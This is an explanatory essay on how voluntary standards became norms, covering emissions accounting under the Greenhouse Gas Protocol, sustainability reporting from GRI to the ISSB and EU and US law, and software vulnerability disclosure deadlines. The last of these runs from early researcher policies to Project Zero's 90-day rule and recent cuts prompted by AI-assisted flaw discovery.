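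Two nearly identical texts still need separate revisions and can diverge over time. GHG Protocol (2026) announced on 29 July that it and ISO would combine them. The new standard will replace ISO 14064-1 and bring together the Protocol's corporate standard and its later documents on Scopes 2 and 3. The two bodies plan to publish a draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text in the last quarter of 2028.

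This time ISO's experts have joined the Protocol's working groups, where they have sat since early 2026. The Protocol's standards board decides what goes into the draft, and ISO's members then vote on the finished text. According to GHG Protocol's plan, the text passes if two thirds of the committee's permanent members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. ISO's members could therefore reject a text that the Protocol's board had already approved.

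The revision may also reopen the compromise over Scope 3. According to KPMG's summary, the proposals would require companies to disclose every category of Scope 3 emissions, subject to a minimum threshold. In 2001 a company that disliked such a rule could have ignored the whole standard. Ignoring it is much harder now that investors, target-setting bodies and regulators ask for reports based on it, so the drafters can probably demand more than their predecessors. They still have to settle a separate dispute over how to count purchased electricity.

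### The UN calculator and the trading schemes

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) conceived its emissions calculator, the GHG Indicator, in 1997, a year before work on the Protocol began. Mark Radka of UNEP told Green that the calculator never competed with the Protocol, because it was a simple tool for small and medium-sized firms to use internally. Green is sceptical, because nothing in the Protocol would have stopped small firms from choosing a simpler tool. The fact that few firms used the calculator suggests to Green that it was a failed standard.

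A more ordinary explanation is that small firms had little reason to count their emissions in 2000, because few investors or customers were asking, and UNEP did little to persuade them. The comparison shows that being first is not enough to make a tool the standard, but it can't show which of the Protocol's advantages mattered, because the two tools differed in audience, purpose, publicity and the number of future users who helped write them.

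More surprisingly, most official emissions trading schemes did not use company-wide totals, even though BP had drawn up its inventory in order to trade. Of the seven schemes operating when Green wrote, only the Chicago Climate Exchange worked at company level, and it adopted the Protocol. Membership was voluntary, and the Exchange was small. Its members traded 69 million tonnes in 2008, compared with 3,093 million in the European Union's scheme.

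The EU's scheme counts emissions at each plant, where a regulator can tie every tonne to the operator that released it. Company totals are less suitable for trading because two companies can count the same tonne, as in the electricity example. If the factory used less electricity and the power station burned less fuel as a result, both companies' inventories would show the reduction, and both might try to sell it. A company trading internally can decide which of its units owns the reduction, but a market of thousands of companies needs a rule that gives each tonne one owner.

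Parts of the Protocol still helped people who could not adopt all of it. Its staff advised on the design of the EU scheme and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a trading scheme for power stations in the north-eastern US. European officials also relied on the cement tool to work out benchmarks for future allowances.

### Green's explanation and its limits

WRI and WBCSD made rules that others chose to follow, although no government had delegated the task to them. Green calls this *private entrepreneurial authority* and explains it in terms of supply and demand.

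The Protocol offered companies three benefits. It saved them the work of inventing a method. It helped them prepare early for regulation, partly by giving them a record of past emissions that might earn them credit for early cuts. It also improved their reputations, which mattered to a company such as Shell after bad publicity over its operations in Nigeria and its Brent Spar oil platform.

On the supply side, governments were not offering these benefits. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for developed countries, allowed emissions trading but did not settle how it would work. The EU distrusted trading, while a US-led group wanted as much of it as possible, and they disagreed until 2001. The UN's climate secretariat therefore had no mandate to work on company accounts. It also had few people to spare, with 58 professional staff for all its work in 2001, compared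 with 22 on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's project team alone. Green adds the precondition that somebody outside government must already have the expertise.

This explanation accounts well for the timing and for why a non-profit and a business association, rather than a UN body, wrote the rules. It also fits events in Europe, where governments that had agreed on emissions trading built their scheme around industrial plants and took only what they needed from the Protocol.

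This explanation fits the UNEP calculator less well. A UN agency had already supplied a tool for companies, so they lacked only a public body willing to put staff and publicity behind one. The EPA's role is also hard to fit. Green acknowledges that government support reassured companies, but if that support was essential, the Protocol's authority was partly public. Nobody knows how many companies would have adopted the Protocol without it.

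The demand-side savings also result partly from the Protocol's success, because a shared method saves a company the most trouble when registries and investors already accept it. These savings help explain why later companies adopted the Protocol, but not why the first ones did. The expectation of regulation better explains the earliest adoptions, and Green's interviews support this explanation.

Green's interviewees tended to credit the Protocol's adoption to its rigour and open drafting. The GHG Management Institute's account suggests that few people were examining technical quality at the time, in which case the Protocol's flexibility may have mattered more. Testing these explanations would require comparing the Protocol with a stricter standard launched in the same years, and there wasn't one.

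The larger difficulty is that Green studied only one standard and chose it because it succeeded. Divided governments, an under-resourced agency and companies worried about future rules are common. If these conditions have often produced no standard, they matter less than they appear to here, and luck or the skill of a few organisers matters more. Green also leaves open whether a group of only companies, or only campaigners, would have written equally good rules.

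## How sustainability reporting went from rival frameworks to law

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol covers one kind of pollution, which companies can count in tonnes. Water use, waste, working conditions and human rights have no common unit, and agreeing on a standard way to report them all took much longer. Four main formats appeared over about twenty years. Three of them came together under one body in the early 2020s, and governments began to make reporting compulsory, though some have since scaled back their requirements.

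### Company reports and the founding of GRI

A few large companies published environmental reports in the 1970s. Only 12% of the largest companies in OECD countries did so in 1992, but the share rose to 24% in 1996 and 28% in 1999 (Brown, de Jong and Lessidrenska, 2009, *The rise of the Global Reporting Initiative*).

By the mid-1990s many companies published reports, but there was almost no way to compare them. Like the salesman in Milgrom's model, a company could choose the headings that showed it at its best. Trade bodies had started writing guidelines for their members, as the European chemical industry's did in 1993, but each set of guidelines added another format.

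In 1997 Ceres, a Boston coalition of investors, environmental groups and trade unions, set out to replace the rival reporting frameworks with a single one. It called the project the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI). The idea came from Robert Massie, the president of Ceres, and Allen White of the Tellus Institute, a non-profit that advised Ceres. Since 1989 Ceres had been asking companies to sign a code of environmental conduct, and it could use their reports to check whether they kept to it.

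Massie and White's draft paper gave two other reasons for standardised reports. Investors could use them to favour sustainable businesses, and campaign groups around the world could use them to hold companies to account. The founders had seen campaigners in the United States do this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a legal register of chemical releases from industrial plants.

Unlike the Protocol, which grew partly out of BP's method, GRI did not grow out of any one company's method. Many companies were already reporting when the convenor became involved, but none had a format that the others wanted to copy.

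### How the founders won acceptance

The founders modelled GRI on US financial reporting, in which listed companies all prepare their accounts by the same rules. Executives and accountants already understood this system, so GRI looked to them like an extension of ordinary practice. The comparison also helped bring American and European accountants' associations onto the first steering committee. Brown and colleagues think their involvement was especially important in persuading US businesses that others were ready for a standard.

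The comparison with financial reporting was flattering to GRI, which had none of the same advantages. Accountants had taken decades to develop the financial rules, nearly everything in a set of accounts is in one unit, and the law requires listed companies to publish their accounts.

Almost anyone could join the steering committee. Massie told organisations they could join and have some control, or stay out and still receive all the information. He also promised that GRI would become independent if it succeeded, since companies might otherwise suspect a plot to make Ceres more powerful. The UN Environment Programme became a partner in 1998, but the founders kept other government agencies off the committee so that nobody would mistake the project for regulation.

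GRI at first covered only environmental matters. Within a year, a working group persuaded it to add social and economic ones. GRI then needed a broad membership, because accountants and engineers could hardly decide by themselves how a company should report on human rights. It published its first official guidelines in June 2000. Its network of participants grew from 200 to more than 2,000 over the next two years, and it separated from Ceres in 2002. By then the founders had raised over $7 million from foundations and the World Bank.

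The founders also avoided threatening anyone who already had power. They offered companies a voluntary alternative to regulation and an efficient way to answer the many requests for information they received. They told campaigners, trade unions, investors and governments that the same reports would serve their purposes too. Massie kept the discussions away from values because he thought that people with different views of society could still agree on practical steps, and that an argument about first principles might break up the coalition.

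Open participation brought in people with incompatible expectations. Small companies found the guidelines too demanding, while the reports' intended users found them too vague. The Protocol's drafters had also let anyone take part, but they asked participants to agree on a much narrower question.

### An institution without its campaigners

Brown, de Jong and Levy (2009), in *Building institutions based on information disclosure*, asked what had become of the GRI founders' aims a decade later. They searched GRI's archives, attended its conferences and interviewed its founders and people from 14 companies, 14 civil society organisations, eight investment bodies and several consultancies.

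They found that GRI had become an established institution. By mid-2006, about 1,000 companies in 65 countries referred to its guidelines in their reports, though fewer than 400 had official approval for following them fully. Large companies had come to see sustainability reports as normal, and consultants, auditors and more than 50 software firms were selling help with producing them. Some companies found the work useful in itself. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO needed 150 employees and 16 months to produce its first report, which attracted a lot of interest among its staff and managers.

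But hardly anyone outside the companies was reading the reports. Companies complained that investors showed little interest and campaigners even less, and companies generally did not read each other's reports. A journalist told the researchers that reporters "just put them on the pile". Of the more than 1,000 people who came to GRI's 2008 conference, about 60 represented non-governmental organisations and only a handful represented trade unions. One early participant said that what had felt like a movement had "turned into a service organization".

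Brown and colleagues trace this partly to the founders' strategy. Massie and White spent most of their effort winning over multinational companies and accountants, perhaps assuming that activists would support them anyway. The open process then favoured organisations that could keep attending, such as consultancies that sell reporting services and can justify sending staff to a working group for years. Small campaign groups with other urgent work usually cannot do this.

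The reports also lacked the information campaigners needed. A group fighting pollution in one town wants to know about one factory, and interviewees complained that GRI reports contained too little about effects on particular communities. The Toxics Release Inventory had data on individual plants, and websites had used those data to show local people the health risks they faced. Nobody was doing the same with GRI reports, partly because too few companies reported to make a ranking worthwhile. Users of financial accounts mostly want the same information, whereas GRI was trying to serve investors, workers, neighbours and consumers in dozens of countries with one document.

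Most of this evidence comes from people who had some connection with GRI. In a German consultancy's survey, more than half of the campaign groups that responded used company reports at least occasionally, but few groups responded, and a larger study found very little use. It is harder to know whether another strategy would have worked better. If GRI had begun by challenging company boards, campaigners might have stayed involved, but companies might not have produced any reports for them to read.

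### Four frameworks and two kinds of materiality

GRI also failed to reduce the number of formats. Brown and colleagues cited estimates that, at the time of their study, more than 30 formats covered environmental, social and economic matters together, and more than 100 covered some of them. One of their interviewees said that a reluctant company would most like to report nothing, but would otherwise want as many reporting systems as possible so that it could pick the most favorable one.

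Three later frameworks competed with GRI for companies' attention. All were mainly for investors, whom GRI had not satisfied. Investment researchers had complained that the descriptive answers in GRI reports were hard to use for rating or ranking companies.

| Framework | First full version | Main readers | What a company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI | 2000 | Anyone the company affects, as well as investors | Its effects on the economy, the environment and people |
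| Integrated reporting | 2013 | Investors | How it creates value over time from resources such as money, staff, knowledge and nature |
| TCFD | 2017 | Investors, lenders and insurers | The risks and opportunities that climate change brings it, and how it manages them |
| SASB | 2018 | Investors | A short list of measures for its industry that are likely to affect its finances |

GRI helped to found the council behind integrated reporting, which wanted companies to explain their finances and their use of other resources in one connected account. The council's framework set out principles and prescribed few figures. SASB, a non-profit based in San Francisco, instead wrote a separate list of what to report for each of 77 industries. An airline following SASB would report on fuel and labour relations, and a software company on data privacy.

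The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up to watch for dangers to the financial system, created the TCFD in 2015 because central bankers had begun to worry that investors were mispricing climate risk. The TCFD made eleven recommendations under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It asked companies to describe how their strategies would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one in which the world limits warming to 2°C or less.

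The frameworks differed most over *materiality*, the test for whether a matter is important enough to report. Under *financial materiality*, a company reports what could affect its own finances. Under *impact materiality*, it reports its significant effects on people and the environment, whether or not they cost it anything. A company with a bottling plant in a dry region might report under the first test that a water shortage could stop production, and under the second that the plant could leave farmers downstream without water.

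Financial materiality and impact materiality often overlap, but they can differ for years. Suppose a company emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in a country that does not charge for emissions. If the government introduces a price of €50 a tonne, the company will owe €50 million a year. Its emissions do the same damage before and after, but an investor who had not expected the price would have seen no reason to ask about them before. Supporters of financial materiality reply that sensible investors look ahead, so serious impacts tend to become financial eventually. That may be true of emissions, but it is less convincing for harm to people who cannot afford lawyers and have little influence over governments.

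SASB, the TCFD and integrated reporting relied on financial materiality or something close to it, while GRI relied on impacts. A company could therefore use several frameworks at once without contradicting itself. Many large American companies did, though they had to collect similar data for several formats.

### The merger into the ISSB

Pressure to merge came largely from investors and financial regulators. In January 2020 Larry Fink, head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, asked companies to report in line with SASB and the TCFD. That September GRI, SASB, CDP, the integrated reporting council and the smaller Climate Disclosure Standards Board announced they would work towards a single system. Securities regulators also wanted a single system, and their candidate to run it was the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards more than 140 jurisdictions already required.

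The Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. SASB and the integrated reporting council had merged earlier that year, and the Foundation absorbed the combined body in 2022, along with the Climate Disclosure Standards Board. The TCFD disbanded in October 2023, and the Foundation took over its monitoring of companies' climate reports.

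GRI's founders had wanted sustainability reports to become as standard as financial accounts. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards used in much of the world, was now setting standards for sustainability reports too, but only to meet investors' needs.

In June 2023 the ISSB published its first two standards, IFRS S1 on sustainability in general and IFRS S2 on climate. Both keep the TCFD's four headings. A company must consult SASB's industry lists when deciding what to report, but it need not report every item on them. S2 also requires scenario analysis, in a form suited to the company's size and skills, and disclosure of Scope 3 emissions after a one-year delay. Some of the ideas in S1 came from integrated reporting, whose own framework remains optional.

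The main omission is impact materiality. Under S1, a company reports risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects, such as its cash flow or its ability to borrow. It may consult GRI's standards on a subject the ISSB has not covered, but only to find information useful to investors. GRI stayed outside the merger but agreed in 2022 to coordinate with the ISSB, so that a company could use GRI's standards to report on its impacts and the ISSB's to report on its finances.

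Brown and colleagues' account of GRI suggests why the ISSB's narrower project settled on a format more easily. Investors disagree about many things, but they all want to know what a company is worth. The ISSB also started with an established standard-setter, and regulators could make companies comply, whereas GRI had to rely on persuasion. It is difficult to tell which of these advantages mattered most, because the ISSB had them all at once.

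### Making the standards compulsory

Legal duties to report existed long before the ISSB. France began requiring social and environmental reports from listed companies in 2002, and within three years more than twice as many French companies were reporting. Some of the people Brown and colleagues interviewed worried that a law would turn reporting into box-ticking. Others pointed out that nobody had agreed how to enforce such a law or check the reports.

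Reporting duties vary among the 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards by July 2026. Australia has phased in compulsory climate reporting since January 2025 but leaves its version of the general standard optional. Brazil loosened its duty by switching to "comply or explain". Investors can therefore expect similar headings from companies in these countries, but some companies may not have to fill them in.

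#### The European Union

The European Union chose a broader test than the ISSB. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), in force since January 2023, requires *double materiality*, under which a company reports both what affects its finances and how it affects people and the environment. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) specify what the reports must contain. Double materiality was much closer than the ISSB's test to what GRI had been asking for.

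It was also meant to reach many more companies. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026), it originally covered listed companies and any large company or group that met two of three thresholds: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. The Commission expected about 50,000 companies to report. The largest listed ones published their first reports in 2025, when the EU was already preparing to cut back the law.

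The amending directive took effect on 18 March 2026. A European company now has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). A manufacturer with 900 employees and €2 billion in turnover, which the old test covered, is now exempt regardless of how much it pollutes. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the change into national law.

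Ministers gave competitiveness as the reason. The EU Council (2026) also wanted to limit a "trickle-down effect", in which large companies that have to report demand data from their small suppliers. Such demands help spread a standard, but they also make more work for the suppliers.

On 3 July 2026 the Commission then adopted revised standards with over 60% fewer mandatory data points. It expects each company's reporting costs to fall by more than 30%, according to PANA's *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026), a notice from Poland's audit regulator. The expected fall in costs is much smaller than the cut in data points, perhaps because companies still have to decide which topics are material and run the systems that collect the data.

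Companies must use the revised standards from the 2027 financial year. After the Commission adopted them, Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the text and could take two more, according to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). The Commission also adopted a separate voluntary standard for companies outside the law's scope, so many companies that were going to be required to report now have a common format that is optional.

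The EU has reduced the number of companies that must report and the detail they must provide. It has kept double materiality, as EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) confirms, and this principle separates its rules from the ISSB's.

#### The US federal rule

American regulators have given up more. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies report their emissions, including Scope 3 in some cases. Businesses objected, and so did the SBA Office of Advocacy, a government office that speaks for small firms. It urged the SEC that year to reconsider how broad the Scope 3 rules were, according to its *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The final version dropped Scope 3 and required only larger companies to report Scopes 1 and 2, and only where those emissions were material.

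Despite these concessions, the rule was challenged in court. The SEC adopted it by three votes to two on 6 March 2024 and suspended it within a month, while a federal appeals court considered the challenges. In March 2025, after a change of administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule. That September, the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed repealing the rule entirely, which is the last event in the chronology in its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Comments closed on 3 August, and the SEC does not seem to have issued a final repeal since.

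In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release* (2026), the SEC's chair explains the agency's change of position. Atkins doubts that the SEC had the authority to adopt its climate disclosure rule, and says that disclosure duties should depend on materiality and avoid "dictating corporate behavior". The ISSB also bases its standards on what matters to investors, but it concludes that climate usually matters enough to justify detailed common rules, whereas the SEC now wants each company to judge for itself. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that older rules still require companies to disclose climate matters that are material to them.

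Information disclosed under those older duties is harder for investors to compare, because one company may describe a flood risk at length while its competitor decides the same risk is not worth mentioning. Public pension managers opposed the repeal, arguing that the information is not always available elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

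#### California

California passed two laws in 2023 that went further than the SEC's rule. SB 253 requires companies to report their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. SB 261 would require companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to report their financial risks from climate change every two years, using the TCFD's format or a successor such as the ISSB's. Business groups challenged both laws as violations of the constitutional right to free speech, which includes some protection against being forced to speak.

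A federal appeals court blocked SB 261 in November 2025 while it heard the case. On 9 November 2026, in the ruling that let California enforce Scope 1 and 2 disclosures, a divided panel found all of SB 261 probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. They regarded that as forcing companies to express opinions on a contested political subject.

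The court applied a much stricter test to SB 261 and the Scope 3 requirement than to the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. It accepted that investors' need for accurate figures justified requiring companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and cited evidence that such requirements reduce emissions. But it thought the state could have encouraged voluntary reports on climate risk instead of requiring them through SB 261. It also doubted that Scope 3 figures based on supplier data or industry averages would be accurate enough to justify the burden, and suggested that the state could publish its own estimates.

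The ruling protects the type of disclosure that BP began with, a count of a company's own emissions, but endangers the forward-looking type that the TCFD added. Financial regulators had asked for forecasts because past emissions do little to help investors predict future losses. The ruling binds only the western states in that court's territory, but opponents of similar laws elsewhere can cite it.

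The ruling is not final, because the court decided only which side was likely to win, and both can still present their full cases at trial. The parties had until about 23 November, according to WilmerHale, to request a rehearing by more judges, and the Supreme Court could also take the case. For now, companies have to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, while Scope 3 reporting, which was due to start in 2027, and all of SB 261 are on hold. Ceres, which started GRI as a voluntary project, reaffirmed its support for both laws after the ruling.

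## How one team's 90-day deadline became the norm for software vulnerabilities

The people who set the usual deadline for publishing software flaws were reporting on other companies' products, whereas emissions and sustainability standards depend on companies agreeing to report on themselves.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. Suppose an outside researcher finds one in a phone's software. If she publishes it immediately, attackers can use it before the company that maintains the software (the vendor) has written a fix. If she tells only the vendor, it may be slow to act, since fixing the flaw costs money and admitting it brings bad publicity. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the same flaw, and the phone's owners don't know they are at risk. A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, then publishes after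 a set number of days even if there is no fix.

Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade before they set a fixed deadline. Project Zero (2019) recalls that vendors took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others.

### Early rules and a failed standard

Around 2000, some vendors complained that researchers were breaking an "unwritten" rule about advance notice. In June 2000, a researcher using the pseudonym rain forest puppy announced a written rule in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, followed in October and gave vendors five working days to reply to a report. Rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that researchers technically didn't owe them any. A vendor that replied and kept in touch could expect as much time as it reasonably needed to fix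 the flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find software flaws work with vendors, announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It allowed exceptions, for instance when attackers were already using a flaw, and was willing to negotiate other dates with vendors.

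In February 2002 two security specialists tried to turn such habits into a common standard. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. eWeek's *Proposal Calls for Quick Response to Flaw Discoveries* lists its main time limits, which differ from the earlier rules as follows:

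| Rule | Time to reply | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0, October 2000 | 5 working days, then an update at least every 5 | No fixed limit while the vendor keeps in touch |
| CERT/CC, October 2000 | No separate limit | 45 days from the first report, with exceptions |
| IETF draft, February 2002 | 7 days to acknowledge the report, 10 for a detailed response | 30 days, with extensions where reasonable |

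Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft after about a month, because reviewers objected that the IETF should deal with technical protocols, not human behaviour. It expired in October 2002 without becoming a standard. That December, Christey (2002) told an IETF mailing list that even the draft's 30-day period had been controversial, because some researchers wanted to give less notice and some vendors wanted more. He knew of no organisation for "best human practices" that had the IETF's visibility and open procedure. Vulnerability disclosure still lacked the kind of convenors that emissions accounting had found by then.

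### Project Zero's clock

Google announced Project Zero in July 2014. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and published earlier if the fix came earlier. Within months it had published flaws in Microsoft and Apple products after both companies missed the deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes these publications as controversial. Strict deadlines could produce awkward results. Project Zero recalls an unnamed vendor whose monthly update was due two days after a deadline expired.

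In February 2015 Google extended the 90-day rule from Project Zero to the whole company and made it slightly more lenient. A deadline that fell on a weekend or US public holiday would move to the next working day. A vendor could also get up to 14 more days if it named a date for its fix within those 14 days. Google said it would hold its own products to the same rule.

Later changes to Project Zero's policy mostly concerned what happens after a fix. The table shows when the team would publish the technical details of the same flaw under successive versions of the policy, counting from the day it told the vendor.

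| Vendor's fix | 2015–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to November 2026 | Since 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | About day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Day 85 | About day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 | Day 90 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 100 or later | Day 100 | Day 120 | Day 90, as there is no grace period |
| Not expected by day 104 | From day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Flaws that attackers are already using have a separate deadline, usually seven days.

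Willis (2020) explained the first change, always publishing details on day 90, as an incentive. A vendor that finished its fix on day 20 would give its customers 70 days to install it before attackers could read about the flaw. Project Zero also hoped that vendors would use the time to fix the underlying problem, since some had been "papering over the cracks". A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors produced fixes. Vendors were still worried about details coming out before most users had installed the update. Project Zero therefore set separate periods of 90 days for vendors to write a fix and 30 more for users to install it.

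This gave vendors more time overall, but Willis presented it as a starting point for later cuts. He expected to move to 84 and 28 days in 2022, partly because fewer deadlines would fall on weekends if the periods were multiples of seven days. Project Zero never made the change, though it didn't need anyone else's approval, so even a custom that one team controls can outlast that team's plans to change it.

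Willis (2025) kept the 90-day deadline but announced a trial in which Project Zero would publicly disclose that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. It would name the vendor, the product and the deadline, but give no technical details. Project Zero wanted to shorten the delay between a vendor's fix and its installation on users' devices, which the 90 days did not cover. For example, a chip maker may fix a driver long before phone makers add the fix to their own software, and phone owners are not safe until they install it.

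The trial also made Google's own lapses easy to see. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue flaws from that year that were still unfixed. Five were in Google's Android or Pixel products, and Project Zero had reported two of those flaws 231 days earlier.

### How many flaws vendors fixed in time

By Project Zero's count in July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws "under deadline", including fixes made in the 14-day grace period after the 90 days. Of the 1,927 flaws since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix.

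In February 2015 Google had reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero found, 85% of them within 90 days. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier one left out flaws that were still open. Even so, the share that met the original deadline seems to have changed little in ten years. Most of the improvement on the old six-month delays probably came early, when vendors first faced a deadline. But vendors may have kept improving while Project Zero moved to harder targets. By 2025 it was concentrating on chips and their drivers, where a fix has to pass through several companies.

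Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These examples come from the team itself and have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. Quick fixes for the flaws Project Zero reported may therefore have delayed fixes for flaws reported by others, and the success rate would not reflect those delays.

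### Why 90 days

When Google adopted the 90-day deadline in 2015, it cited three existing deadlines: 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo, and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws from researchers. Google called its choice "middle-of-the-road" and said it felt "reasonably calibrated" to the state of the industry.

Google's data came from a deadline already in force, so they showed that vendors could usually meet 90 days but not whether 60 or 120 would have protected users better. Answering that would have required knowing how often attackers discover the same flaws, how quickly vendors work under different deadlines and how much harm early publication does. Project Zero says it cannot know for certain whether an attacker has already found a flaw it reports.

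Willis's reasoning in 2021 confirms that vendors' capacity was the main consideration. He wanted a deadline that most vendors could consistently meet, and intended to shorten it later. This approach is defensible, since vendors have little reason to try to meet an impossible deadline. But it means that 90 days was an estimate of what vendors could manage, and is weak evidence of how long users could safely wait.

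The 90-day deadline spread anyway. Google invited other researchers to copy its policy word for word, and *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from a project that promotes model disclosure policies, found that the industry had "largely converged" on 90 days. The convergence was never complete. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* kept its 45-day deadline, the security company Rapid7 (2022) set a 60-day standard, and ZDI still allowed 120 days. Most programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws also leave publication to the company in charge.

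A formal standard, ISO/IEC 29147, did eventually appear, but it sets no common number of days before publication, so the finder and the vendor still have to choose one. That question had divided reviewers of the IETF draft, and it remained a matter of custom. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026) dates the standard's first edition to February 2014 and its second to October 2018. The standard covers how vendors receive reports, communicate with the people who send them and tell users about a fix. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and repair flaws internally.

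### Publishing without consent

Vendors can't opt out of the 90-day deadline the way companies can decline to report under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol where no law requires it. Project Zero already has the information and can publish it without the vendor's agreement. Publication is also the penalty for missing the deadline, so the rule needs no regulator to enforce it.

This helps explain how Project Zero's deadline became a norm when the IETF draft did not. Christey and Wysopal wanted a text that both researchers and vendors would accept. Project Zero consulted vendors and changed its rules after hearing from them, but it could act without their approval. Any researcher who liked the policy could adopt it alone. Rivals did not have to agree on definitions first, because the deadline was measured in days, a unit everyone already understood.

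The threat to publish works only if vendors believe it. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension ran to 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. If extensions had been common, vendors would have had good reason to ask for one instead of hurrying.

Users bear some of the risk of this arrangement but have no say in it. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers, because each report usually covers only one part of a working attack and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw. That is plausible for the years before 2026, but the team would also need to believe it to justify its policy.

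The power to publish is also unequal. Google can afford a legal dispute with a vendor, whereas an independent researcher may back down after one lawyer's letter. Christey and Wysopal wanted to reduce legal threats in 2002. Since 2014 some companies have promised not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure policies, which helps, though the companies still set the conditions. Belgium has offered researchers legal protection since 2023, but only if they get permission from the national cybersecurity centre before publishing. A researcher who wants that protection can't threaten to publish as Project Zero does.

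### Reporting duties in law

The main laws on security incidents impose a different duty. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to tell investors about a cyber incident after deciding it was material. The company therefore had some control over when the four days began, unlike a manufacturer facing the 24-hour limit in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's reporting duties also cover severe security incidents.

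Both laws require the affected company to report on itself, so they are closer to emissions rules than to Project Zero's policy. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to have a policy for handling reports from outsiders. This will make some of ISO/IEC 29147's recommendations compulsory, but it will not set the number of days before public disclosure.

### What AI has done to the deadline

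A 90-day deadline makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. AI has weakened that assumption. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Attackers have similar tools. They can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another 30 days protects users much less than it did.

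An invented example shows how much the rate of discovery matters. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a particular flaw, they have about a 12% chance of finding it within 90 days. At 5% a week, the chance rises to about 48%. A 30-day deadline would cut that 48% to about 20% if the vendor has a fix ready by then. Otherwise, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once.

With few exceptions, Project Zero now publishes a flaw on day 90 whether or not there is a fix. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team chose to phase in the cuts because vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose users while vendors were still speeding up their work. Vendors also feared that fixing the flaws Project Zero reported would delay work on more serious ones, and that companies with no hope of meeting a deadline would stop trying.

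Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other organisations' software, had also been using 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Silvanovich rejects that distinction, arguing that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also said that some serious flaws were past its existing deadline but still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

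A vendor that learns of a critical flaw in March 2027 will have 30 days if the report comes from Anthropic, 45 if it comes from CERT/CC and 60 if it comes from Project Zero. Teams are moving away from a shared deadline, at least for now. Some people doubt that any fixed embargo can keep up with AI. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour of what it concerned. This also calls into question Willis's 2025 assumption that naming a product in Project Zero's early announcements would not materially help attackers. Fox (2026), writing for the software vendor Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI should not override a process built on human judgement and trust.

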